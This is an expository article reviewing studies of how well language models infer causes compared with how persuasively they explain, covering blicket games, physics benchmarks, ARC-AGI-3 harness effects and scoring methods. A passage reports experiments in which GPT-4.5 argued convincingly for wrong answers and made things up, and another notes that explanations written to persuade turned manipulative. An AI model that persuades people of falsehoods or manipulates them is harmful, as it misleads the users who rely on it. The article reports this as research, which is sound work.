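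That rule is not inherently harder. The researchers wrote a program that always chose the move with the highest expected information gain, and it solved every game under both rules in a similar number of moves. The two rules suit opposite strategies. Under "any one", a player can place objects one at a time on an empty machine, and the light comes on for each blicket. A player can solve "both together" by filling the machine and taking objects off one at a time, because the light goes out for each blicket. Testing mostly single objects therefore works well under the first rule but poorly under the second.

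Poor experiments explain only part of the models' errors. When the researchers gave them the program's moves and results, all the models did better on "both together" games, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. The others still drew wrong conclusions from evidence that was enough to determine the answer.

The study also allows a rough comparison of how much models write with how well they infer. With eight objects, accuracy tended to rise with the information a model had gathered (rank correlation 0.76) and to fall with the length of its responses to the final questions (−0.30). The second correlation doesn't show that writing more caused the errors, because each data point combined a model, a prompt and a rule, and models may write more on harder problems.

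GX-Chen and colleagues were able to remove the bias by having the model list several explanations, treat them as equally likely, and choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. When the list was long enough, models did as well under "both together" as under "any one". The form for writing out a causal graph had a similar effect on Corr2Cause. In both cases, it is unclear how much of the skill the researchers supplied.

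### Children, adults and newer models

Adults can show the same bias. GX-Chen and colleagues took their human data from *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues, 2017). In this version, learners first see how the machine responds to one set of objects, then see new objects, A, B and C, on the same machine. Neither A nor B does anything alone, but A and C together turn on the light. Nobody tries C alone, so either C is sufficient or the machine needs both A and C. Someone who has just seen that this machine needs two objects should conclude that A is a blicket.

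Four-year-olds tended to draw this conclusion. Adults leaned toward "any one" even after seeing evidence for the other rule, and so did the language models when given a text version. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports the same difference between children and adults in Peru. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned the bias from their training text, most of which adults wrote. The similarity fits that explanation, but a general preference for simpler rules could produce the same answers.

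The adults in the earlier experiments could only watch. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) recruited 306 adults and let a third of them choose their own tests on a machine with four objects. Another third watched the tests of someone in the first group. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who saw results for tests they hadn't proposed. So part of the apparent adult bias came from having no control over the evidence. That can't explain why the 2025 models did worse under "both together", because they chose their own moves.

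Samiei and colleagues also gave their task to six models. The table shows how often each player got both the objects and the rule right.

| Player | "Any one" | "Both together" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults choosing their own tests | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
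| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Every model did worse under "both together", but GPT-5 beat the average adult under each rule. The researchers conclude that even strong models generally remain below top human performance. But they formed the top group by choosing six people per rule who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it on accuracy. In the "both together" games that they solved, GPT-5 needed an average of 10.4 tests, the adults 11.2 and the top six 8.5. GPT-5's lead over the adults is less certain than it appears from the counts, because its 24 games under each rule covered only six arrangements, played four times each.

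Newer models may also recognise the task. The researchers called the objects "nexioms" to make it less familiar, but psychologists have published on blickets for decades, and a model that recognises the setup can narrow the possibilities to two rules before testing anything. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) makes guessing harder by adding a third rule, under which either of two blickets alone turns on the machine but both together do not. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) studies agents with added software to structure their reasoning. Every agent solved the standard "any one" and "both together" games in every run, which suggests that the two original rules are becoming too easy to reveal much about the best systems.

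### Altered laws of physics

Tianshi Zheng and colleagues released NewtonBench in 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in April 2026. It uses physical laws instead of a machine with a light. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task modifies a known law, and the model has to choose experiments and recover the new equation.

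Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of its square. A model that relies on memory will expect doubling the distance between two masses to cut the force to a quarter, as it does under Newton's law. A model that measures the force at 1, 2 and 4 metres might find 64, 8 and 1 units. Each doubling divides the force by eight, which is 2³, so the force falls with the cube of the distance.

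*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes 27 tasks in each area of physics, one for each combination of three difficulty levels, three versions of the law and three settings. In the simplest setting, the model studies the law in isolation. In the other two, the law is part of a system with other, known equations, and the model has to separate its effect from theirs.

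The same study scores answers in two ways. Symbolic accuracy is the share of answers whose equation is mathematically equivalent to the true law, ignoring the values of constants. An AI judge, Gemini 4 Argon, makes this comparison. The second measure is the prediction error on 5,000 inputs:

RMSLE = √( (1/N) Σ [log(ŷᵢ + 1) − log(yᵢ + 1)]² )

Here ŷ is the predicted value and y the true one. The logarithms make the metric measure proportional error, so predicting 2,000 when the true value is 1,000 adds about the same error as predicting 200 when it is 100. Symbolic accuracy matters because a flexible curve can have a small prediction error over the tested range even if its equation is wrong.

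Recovering an altered law may require less discovery than it seems. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that in NewtonBench the model already knows which variables are relevant. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) objects more broadly that interactive physics benchmarks typically present familiar laws with shifted parameters and leave the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. In the gravity example, a model that expects the force to depend on some power of the distance only has to find the exponent. DiscoverPhysics therefore uses individually designed worlds with unusual force laws. The model places test particles, takes noisy measurements of their paths, and refines its guess at the law.

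In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), fourteen of the basic scenes each change one physical law, while a control scene, a room with three movable balls, follows ordinary physics. A model that reports a strange law in the control scene is probably biased toward finding a trick, much as the models in *The Riddle Riddle* were biased toward clever answers to plain questions.

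### Predicting orbits without finding the force

A system can predict what will happen without having learned why. Vafa and colleagues found an example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). The network they used predicted the orbits of planets accurately, but it was a small network specialised for orbital mechanics, not a general language model.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers developed an inductive bias probe. It relies on the idea that the way a network generalises from a few examples reveals what it already assumes. The probe had three steps:

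1. They trained the network further on a small set of examples in which the correct output at each point of an orbit was the force.
2. They had it predict the force at other points.
3. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions.

The search found a nonsensical law. If what the network learned had been organised around Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, and the search should have found something close to F = Gm₁m₂/r².

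Kepler published his account of elliptical orbits in 1609, and astronomers could use it to predict the planets' positions without a force law, long before Newton explained the orbits by gravity in 1687. The network may have found a comparable shortcut. The probe can't show that the network had no general rule, because the researchers tested for only one quantity, and the network might follow orbits by a rule from which the force is hard to recover. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the mechanism. It is weaker evidence about large language models, whose training text includes Newton's law many times over.

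### Unfamiliar games

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduced WorldTest, a method for testing whether a player can use what it has learned about a world. WorldTest derives new challenges from the world and scores only what the player does in them, so a good explanation does not raise the score. AutumnBench applies this method to 43 small grid worlds, with 129 tasks that involve predicting missing frames, detecting changes and planning.

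The researchers compared 517 people with five leading reasoning models of the time. People did better in every world and on every type of task, with nearly optimal scores, while the models frequently failed. Resetting the world also made up a larger share of people's actions. A reset lets a player repeat an experiment with one thing changed, so this may have helped people learn more, but something else could have caused both the more frequent resets and the higher scores.

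These results date from October 2025, and scores on a similar benchmark have since risen sharply. That benchmark, ARC-AGI-3 from the ARC Prize Foundation, also consists of unfamiliar games. An agent gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all the games. ARC Prize reports a percentage score and compares how many actions models and people need.

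When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, which ARC Prize's revised launch paper gives for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around the model that manages its memory and tools. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two versions:

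| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Astra's score | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also warns against the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

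OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra's release. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the results of letting Sol keep its reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six with these settings. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness. That is a developer's claim about its own product, so it carries less weight than ARC Prize's results.

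Since Astra solved nearly everything with the adapter, its failures in the Standard harness can't mostly reflect an inability to infer the rules. Which score is better depends on the question. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The adapter gives a model something closer to a person's memory, since people don't forget what they were thinking after each move. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of discovery, as it is for a scientist with a notebook, but a score that includes it measures note-taking as well as causal inference. A low score therefore can't show by itself that a model is unable to infer causes.

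The adapter doesn't explain the whole rise since March, because Astra reached 62.7% without it. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person. This looks like forming and using a hypothesis about a mechanism. Practice may also have contributed, since developers could train models on similar games once the format was public. Such training might teach a general skill at learning new rules, or only habits that suit this type of game. Testing the same model on very different worlds would help to tell which. Still, the best models no longer score near zero, as they did in March, and it is no longer true that they can't learn new rules through interaction.

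### A claimed discovery in biology

A game's designers know its rules and can tell when a model has found them, but in research nobody knows the answer in advance, and even the source of a discovery can be unclear. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude agents had made a discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

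About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The string was next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

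The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein. Human scientists carried out the laboratory experiments. Anthropic released the results as a preprint, before other scientists had reviewed them.

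A group at the University of Copenhagen says it already knew about the system. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports what the biologist Mestre told The New York Times. Mestre's team had studied the system for four years but had not yet published its findings. Mestre said the team had also used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and had provided important findings about the enzyme while doing so. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached its result by its own reasoning or with some guidance from the team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records.

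Outsiders can't easily check this reply. Benchmark designers can largely avoid the problem by inventing the rule themselves. Even if Claude had no help from the Copenhagen work, it found an unusual pattern in DNA, not a causal mechanism. Anthropic's first experiments suggest the system may be programmable, like CRISPR, but the company says the system's function is still unknown.

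## Scoring the explanation and the causal claim in the same answer

Most studies so far have measured persuasive argument and causal inference separately, so they can't establish a gap between the two. The persuasion and Corr2Cause experiments used different questions and mostly different models, and a shift on an attitude scale can't be compared with an F1 score. Even if researchers gave one model both tests, a low score on one might only mean that its questions were harder.

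Scoring the explanation and the causal claim in the same answer keeps the model and the question the same, and lets researchers count how often a good explanation comes with a wrong conclusion. Mismatches occur in both directions. In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), which tests models on visual puzzles, some models reasoned badly but chose the right answer, while others reasoned correctly but chose the wrong one. This design doesn't control for difficulty, because explaining a problem can be easier or harder than solving it.

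### Explanations and actions in two technical tasks

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a model explain a technical problem and then act on its explanation. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check, and the experiments ran from late December 2025 to late January 2026. At each step, the model read some measurements, proposed a cause, chose one change from a fixed list and saw the result.

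In the first task, the model tried to make ten small numerical programs run faster. It chose from 12 hints to the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. It could see a few counts, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory, or cache, but these give little information about what happens inside the processor.

In the second task, the model tuned hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that control how a neural network trains. It chose from 24 changes to the training of one small image-recognition network. It could see more direct evidence than in the first task, including the network's error (its loss) and whether training was stable.

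| | Scoring | Compiler hints | Hyperparameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful action | The change improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| Grounded explanation | The measurements changed as the explanation predicted | 41% | 90% |
| Coherence | No score; assumed constant | – | – |
| Action minus explanation | | +31 points | −30 points |

With one program, the model recommended vectorisation, which makes a single instruction work on several numbers at once, and expected it to reduce cache misses. The program ran faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup must have come from something else. With the neural network, the model correctly worked out that switching to another training algorithm had made training unstable. It then limited the size of the gradients, a standard remedy, but the loss on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

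Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to observability, meaning how much the available measurements reveal about the underlying causes. When the measurements reveal little, the model relies on rules of thumb from its training text, which often work for reasons it can't check. When they reveal more, the model can identify the cause, but that isn't enough to choose a remedy.

### Can observability explain the opposite gaps?

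The two tasks differ in much more than observability. As Chacón Sartori acknowledges, the hyperparameter task had twice as many options, its settings interact in complicated ways, and the training text probably contains more consistent advice about compilers. He therefore claims only that the gap varies with observability, not that observability causes it.

He argues that difficulty alone can't explain the reversal, because a harder task should lower both scores. But diagnosis and treatment can vary in difficulty separately. Doctors can easily recognise a cold but can't cure it, while people relieved headaches with aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. We don't need two separate medical abilities to explain this. For the same reason, the opposite gaps aren't a double dissociation like that of the patients H.M. and K.F., who differed from each other on comparable memory tests, whereas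 here the same model took different tests. A better experiment, which Chacón Sartori suggests, would make the measurements in the hyperparameter task less informative and change nothing else.

We also can't tell from the percentages how often a good explanation came with a successful action. At the compiler task's rates, 100 steps would include 72 successful actions and 41 grounded explanations. If all 41 grounded explanations came with successful actions, only 31 of the other 59 steps (53%) would succeed. If all 28 failures had grounded explanations, only 13 of the 41 steps with grounded explanations (32%) would succeed, compared with all of the other 59. So the same two percentages are compatible with a good explanation being a strong sign of success or of failure. The data are public, so someone could work out which is closer to the truth.

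The small amount of evidence is another weakness. The paper describes ten steps of hyperparameter tuning and mentions no repeated runs. Nine grounded explanations and six successful actions in ten steps would give exactly the reported 90% and 60%. If the figures come from those counts, the 30-point gap is a difference of three steps. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps is also wide, from 33 to 91 points.

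The compiler experiment was larger, with more than 4,000 program runs, but many were repeats to make the timing more reliable. In the vectorisation example, the best speedup was only 1.3%, so a "successful" action may hardly have helped. In a follow-up experiment that varied how many earlier steps the model could see, actions succeeded only 33.3% of the time with five earlier steps and 20.0% with ten. The paper doesn't explain why these rates are lower than the 72% in its main result.

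The study's largest omission for the question of persuasive argument is coherence. Chacón Sartori didn't score it because the model had to set out its reasoning in a fixed format, but a model can fill in every field and still contradict itself. Nobody rated whether the explanations were convincing, either. The study compares explaining with acting, so it has good examples of wrong explanations for useful actions, but it doesn't show whether the wrong explanations were as persuasive as the right ones.

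### Scoring causal links in long answers

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) scored longer explanations in *The Illusion of What If*. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions about imaginary situations, such as what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. They adapted the questions from websites such as Quora and AlternateHistory. There are 113 questions on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 that combine the two.

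These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers developed a scoring method called PRISM. GPT-5.4 splits each answer into separate claims and draws arrows for the links between them. It then judges each causal link. The first score, the Process Metric, is

PM = causal links that the answer's text supports / all causal links extracted from the answer

The second score, the Rubric Metric, comes from marking the answer out of ten on several criteria written for that question, such as mechanisms, consequences and uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two scores.

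To see what the Process Metric measures, consider this invented answer to the question of what Earth would be like if it had never had a Moon: "Without the Moon, the tides would be weaker. Weaker tides would leave a narrower strip of shore between high and low water, so animals would have taken longer to move onto land. Weaker tides would also cause the sea to lose its salt. A day would last fewer hours." Suppose GPT-5.4 extracts five causal links from it.

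| Link | Does the text state the link? | Is it true? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Moon → weaker tides | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Weaker tides → narrower shore | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Narrower shore → later land animals | Yes | Uncertain | 1 |
| Weaker tides → less salty sea | Yes | No | 1 |
| No Moon → shorter days | No, only implied | Yes | 0 |

The score is 4/5, or 80%. The claim about salt is false but gets full credit because the answer states it clearly. The claim about shorter days is true, since the Moon's pull has slowed Earth's rotation, but it gets no credit because the last sentence doesn't give the missing Moon as the reason. Deleting that sentence would raise the score to 100%, even though it would remove a true claim and leave the false one about salt.

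This follows from the judge's instructions, which rule out outside knowledge and make "no" the default. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the metric doesn't establish whether a causal claim is true in the real world. It detects answers that jump between events without connecting them, but also penalises writers who leave an obvious connection unstated.

The Rubric Metric depends more on facts. A major factual error, for example, caps an answer's average at six out of ten. But the metric also penalises omissions. One answer about the women pilots got 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on its five criteria, a score of 50%. It lost marks for not describing an earlier change that would have made the policy possible, and for not mentioning the Soviet Union's women pilots. The prompt only told the model to answer "carefully and directly", so a sensible short answer can get a low score even if it contains no causal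 mistake.

### What a score of 64.6% means

| Model | Process Metric | Rubric Metric | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

GPT-5.5 scored 64.6%, but Wang and colleagues don't report scores for answers written by people, so we don't know whether the best models fall short of people. Historians and physicists might also score well below 100%. Answers that merely restated the question scored 6.0%, and four smaller models scored between 40.8% and 44.4%, so the test can distinguish weak answers from stronger ones.

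The researchers also checked the scoring against human judgment. Three audits found that 89% to 92% of the extracted links were valid, so even a faultless answer might lose some points because GPT-5.4 misread it. PRISM's final scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores, while the human raters' scores correlated at 0.94 with one another. A GPT judge could have favoured GPT-5.5, but when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers instead, the ranking stayed the same and final scores changed by only 0.6 points on average. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one judge, but it doesn't show that high-scoring explanations are true, because a person following the same rules would also give the salt claim full credit.

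Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning, but they didn't measure fluency and told the judge not to reward it. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) has a judge rate how well a model's chess reasoning reads, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether or not the chess is correct. This score isn't purely about style, since it also covers logical flow and penalises circular reasoning. With such a score for each WhatIfBench answer, researchers could check whether the most fluent answers have the weakest causal links, or whether fluency and causal links improve together.

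The same six models were also tested on CounterBench, which has formal causal questions with definite answers, so their ranks at explaining causes can be compared with their ranks at calculating causal answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on CounterBench but fourth on WhatIfBench, and the rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published rankings, is only 0.2. This fits the claim that good explanations don't predict good causal inference across models.

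But six models are too few to establish this, and their CounterBench scores all fell between 77% and 86%. A random forest with no causal knowledge got 79% in the study mentioned earlier, so the differences between models may have little to do with causal inference. The WhatIfBench ranking correlated much more strongly (0.94) with a general index of model ability, so models that are better overall tended to write better causal explanations, at least by PRISM's standards.

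### Explanations for right and wrong predictions

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) found that a model's explanations are related to its accuracy, since they differ between right and wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 classified about 100,000 film reviews, news articles and short descriptions, and explained each choice. Patil also trained simple classifiers that give every word a positive or negative weight for each label. He used these weights to find the words in each text that most strongly supported or opposed a label, then counted how many of them the explanation mentioned.

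| Texts | Supporting words mentioned, right / wrong predictions | Opposing words mentioned, right / wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short descriptions | 51.5% / 30.2% | 12.0% / 21.1% |
| News articles | 53.4% / 47.2% | 15.4% / 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% / 21.2% | 13.0% / 19.8% |

(These results use logistic regression as the simple classifier, but another type of classifier gave the same pattern.)

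The explanations for wrong predictions mentioned more opposing words and fewer supporting ones in all three sets. This suggests that explanation and accuracy are partly linked, but the link may not help a reader. As the experiments are described, a word counts as supporting or opposing the label that the simple classifier chose, which isn't always DeepSeek-R1's label. Suppose a negative review calls the acting brilliant and the story dull, and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it positive, citing "brilliant". If the simple classifier correctly labels the review negative, "brilliant" counts as an opposing word, even though it is a good argument for DeepSeek-R1's wrong label.

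Opposing words seem to mislead DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy was 87.7% when Patil removed them from the news articles, compared with 85.4% when he removed random words. So the explanations for wrong predictions may point to what caused the mistake. That would make them useful to someone looking for errors, but not necessarily less convincing to everyone else.

*Exploring the Reliability of Self-explanation and its Relationship with Classification* (2025) found a similar link in financial classification, where factual errors and contradictions in small models' explanations were statistically related to the accuracy of their answers. Neither study tested causal inference. The financial study includes a measure called "causality", but it measures whether an explanation is logically consistent with the classification.

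### Comparing persuasive right and wrong answers

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of how persuasive a model's explanations are when it gets a new causal problem right and when it gets one wrong, but some researchers have come close.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.5 argue for right or wrong answers to the same 30 questions. Half were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. In the first experiment, 123 students answered all the questions and then discussed five of them with the model. In the last discussion, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded students 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

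Arguing for the right answer did help in the first discussion. Across this experiment and a second one with 128 students, the model succeeded 84% of the time when it argued for right answers and 57% when it argued for wrong ones. The researchers had chosen these questions from the ones students felt most sure about, with average confidence above 90%, whereas students felt unsure about the last question. A likely explanation is that people can resist a wrong argument when they know something about the subject. If so, right answers may have little advantage on causal problems that are unfamiliar to readers.

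The model's arguments also had more effect than its answer alone. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the model argued against correct answers that students felt very sure about. Students switched to the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation, compared with 17% after a message that only stated that answer.

Jones and colleagues chose which answer the model would defend and let it make things up. The model's own mistakes might be more convincing than its arguments for an assigned answer, because they come from reasoning that misled the model itself. They might also be less convincing, because a model that is trying to deceive can avoid the weak points in its case.

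Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible right and wrong answers to 100 common-sense questions seemed. Raters saw each answer with arguments by GPT-4o for it, against it, or both. Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem almost half a point more plausible than they had in an earlier study without arguments. They made right answers seem less plausible, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. The average difference between right and wrong answers fell from 1.76 points to 1.03 on one set of questions, and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the other. But here too the model defended answers that someone else had chosen, and common-sense questions are about familiar things.

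*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Cai et al., 2026) also compared explanations of right and wrong answers. It found that a model's fluent reasoning makes AI judges more likely to accept a wrong answer. People may respond differently, so AI judges can't replace human readers here.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods:

1. Generate new causal problems with known answers, such as Corr2Cause questions with seven variables. In half of them, the causal claim should follow from the evidence, so that readers can't do well just by doubting every claim.
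2. Have the same model answer each problem many times, without telling it to persuade anyone. Keep the problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.
3. Pair a right answer with a wrong answer to the same problem, choosing explanations of similar length.
4. Give each reader the problem and one of the two explanations. Ask how likely the causal claim is to be true before and after reading it.
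5. Compare how far right and wrong explanations move readers toward their conclusions.

Pairing answers to the same problem matters because models make more mistakes on hard problems, and readers may find any explanation of a hard problem less convincing. The second step leaves out instructions to persuade because these instructions can change more than how convincing a text is. When Marusich and colleagues asked for extremely persuasive explanations, the model also used exaggerated and manipulative language.

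Readers need all the evidence the model had. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical paper in economics, proves that someone can lead an audience to a false causal conclusion without lying about the data, by choosing which variables to reveal. In the earlier medicine example, someone could report the recovery rates accurately, leave out how ill the patients were, and convince people that the medicine is harmful. If an explanation left out evidence and readers couldn't see the original problem, the experiment would partly measure the effect of the omission.

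The experiment should also include readers who know how to use causal graphs, to test whether wrong explanations still persuade people who can check them.

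## Checking whether the test itself produces the gap

Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence for a gap comes mostly from scores on different tests. A low score on a causal inference test may reflect the model's ability, but it may also result from harder questions, a limit on answer length, a mistake in the answer key or an unreliable grader. All four have affected published results.

### One ability, two very different scores

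A model can score very differently on two tests of the same ability if one test is harder. Exam designers often describe this with a formula from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Suppose a single ability lies behind both argument and causal inference, an argument item has difficulty −1, and a causal item has difficulty 2.5. A model with ability 1 then has a 1/(1 + e^−2) = 88% chance of success on the argument item and a 1/(1 + e^1.5) = 18% chance on the causal item.

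| Ability | Argument item | Causal item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 88% | 18% |
| 4 | 99% | 82% |

The model has only one ability, even though the middle row looks like a jagged profile. The progress from row to row is misleading too. The argument score rises by 38 points between the first two rows and by 11 between the last two, while the causal score rises by 15 and then by 64. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that models learned to argue first and to infer causes later.

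Geoffrey Loftus described the general problem in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978). We rarely know how a percentage score relates to the ability it measures, and stretching or compressing the scale can make a difference between two gaps appear or disappear. In the example, the gap goes from 47 percentage points to 70 and then to under 20, but if we convert each percentage to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), the gap is 3.5 in every row.

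A reversal is stronger evidence because rescaling can't remove it. Suppose model X argues better than model Y, but Y is better at causal inference. Any change of scale that keeps scores in order will leave X ahead on argument and Y ahead on causal inference. The one-ability formula can't produce this pattern, since the model with more ability has a better chance on every item, however hard it is. This is why neuropsychologists want a pair of patients like H.M. and K.F. rather than one patient with uneven scores.

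John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988) that one underlying factor can produce even a reversal if more of it helps on one test and hurts on the other. Caution might be such a factor. A more cautious model could draw fewer unjustified causal conclusions but persuade fewer people because it adds so many caveats. To rule out a single factor, researchers need to find, in the same data, some comparisons in which the two scores rise together and others in which one rises while the other falls.

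A reversal also doesn't show that a system has separate parts for the two abilities. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that read words aloud. Some damage mainly affected concrete words and other damage mainly affected abstract ones, although the network had no separate component for either.

The clearest reversal described so far is in the compass task of Wu and colleagues, where GPT-4 beat PaLM 2 on the usual map, with north at the top, but lost badly when south was at the top. One ability can't explain that result, but nobody would conclude that models have separate faculties for the two maps, and GPT-4 may just have kept reverting to the usual directions. The nearest example for argument and causal inference is that GPT-5.5 wrote the best causal explanations on WhatIfBench, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best on CounterBench.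 This reversal is weak evidence because the CounterBench scores were close.

### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence (what someone knows or can do) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). For example, people who know the grammar of their language still lose track of long sentences. Chaz Firestone, who studies human perception, applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine that fails a task may still have the relevant ability, because some other constraint can keep the machine from showing it.

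Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank measured this effect in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). An auxiliary demand is anything a test requires beyond the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, if a researcher asks a model whether a sentence is grammatical, the model also has to understand a question about grammar. The researcher can avoid that demand by checking whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version. Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding formats in several areas, including analogies. Models did worse when the format demanded more, and the loss was greater for smaller models and for those with less training.

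The Corr2Cause results look similar, since writing out the graph helped the weakest models most. The form Sun and colleagues used removed a demand, but it also specified which parts of the graph to look for.

Without further evidence, anyone can dismiss any failure as a performance problem. This explanation is useful only if researchers name a specific demand of the test and predict that the score will recover when they remove it without giving the model extra help.

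### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started the best-known argument about whether a failure was one of competence or performance. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
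| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

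The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On every puzzle, their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which was about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Puzzles that needed more moves weren't always harder, since Claude was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

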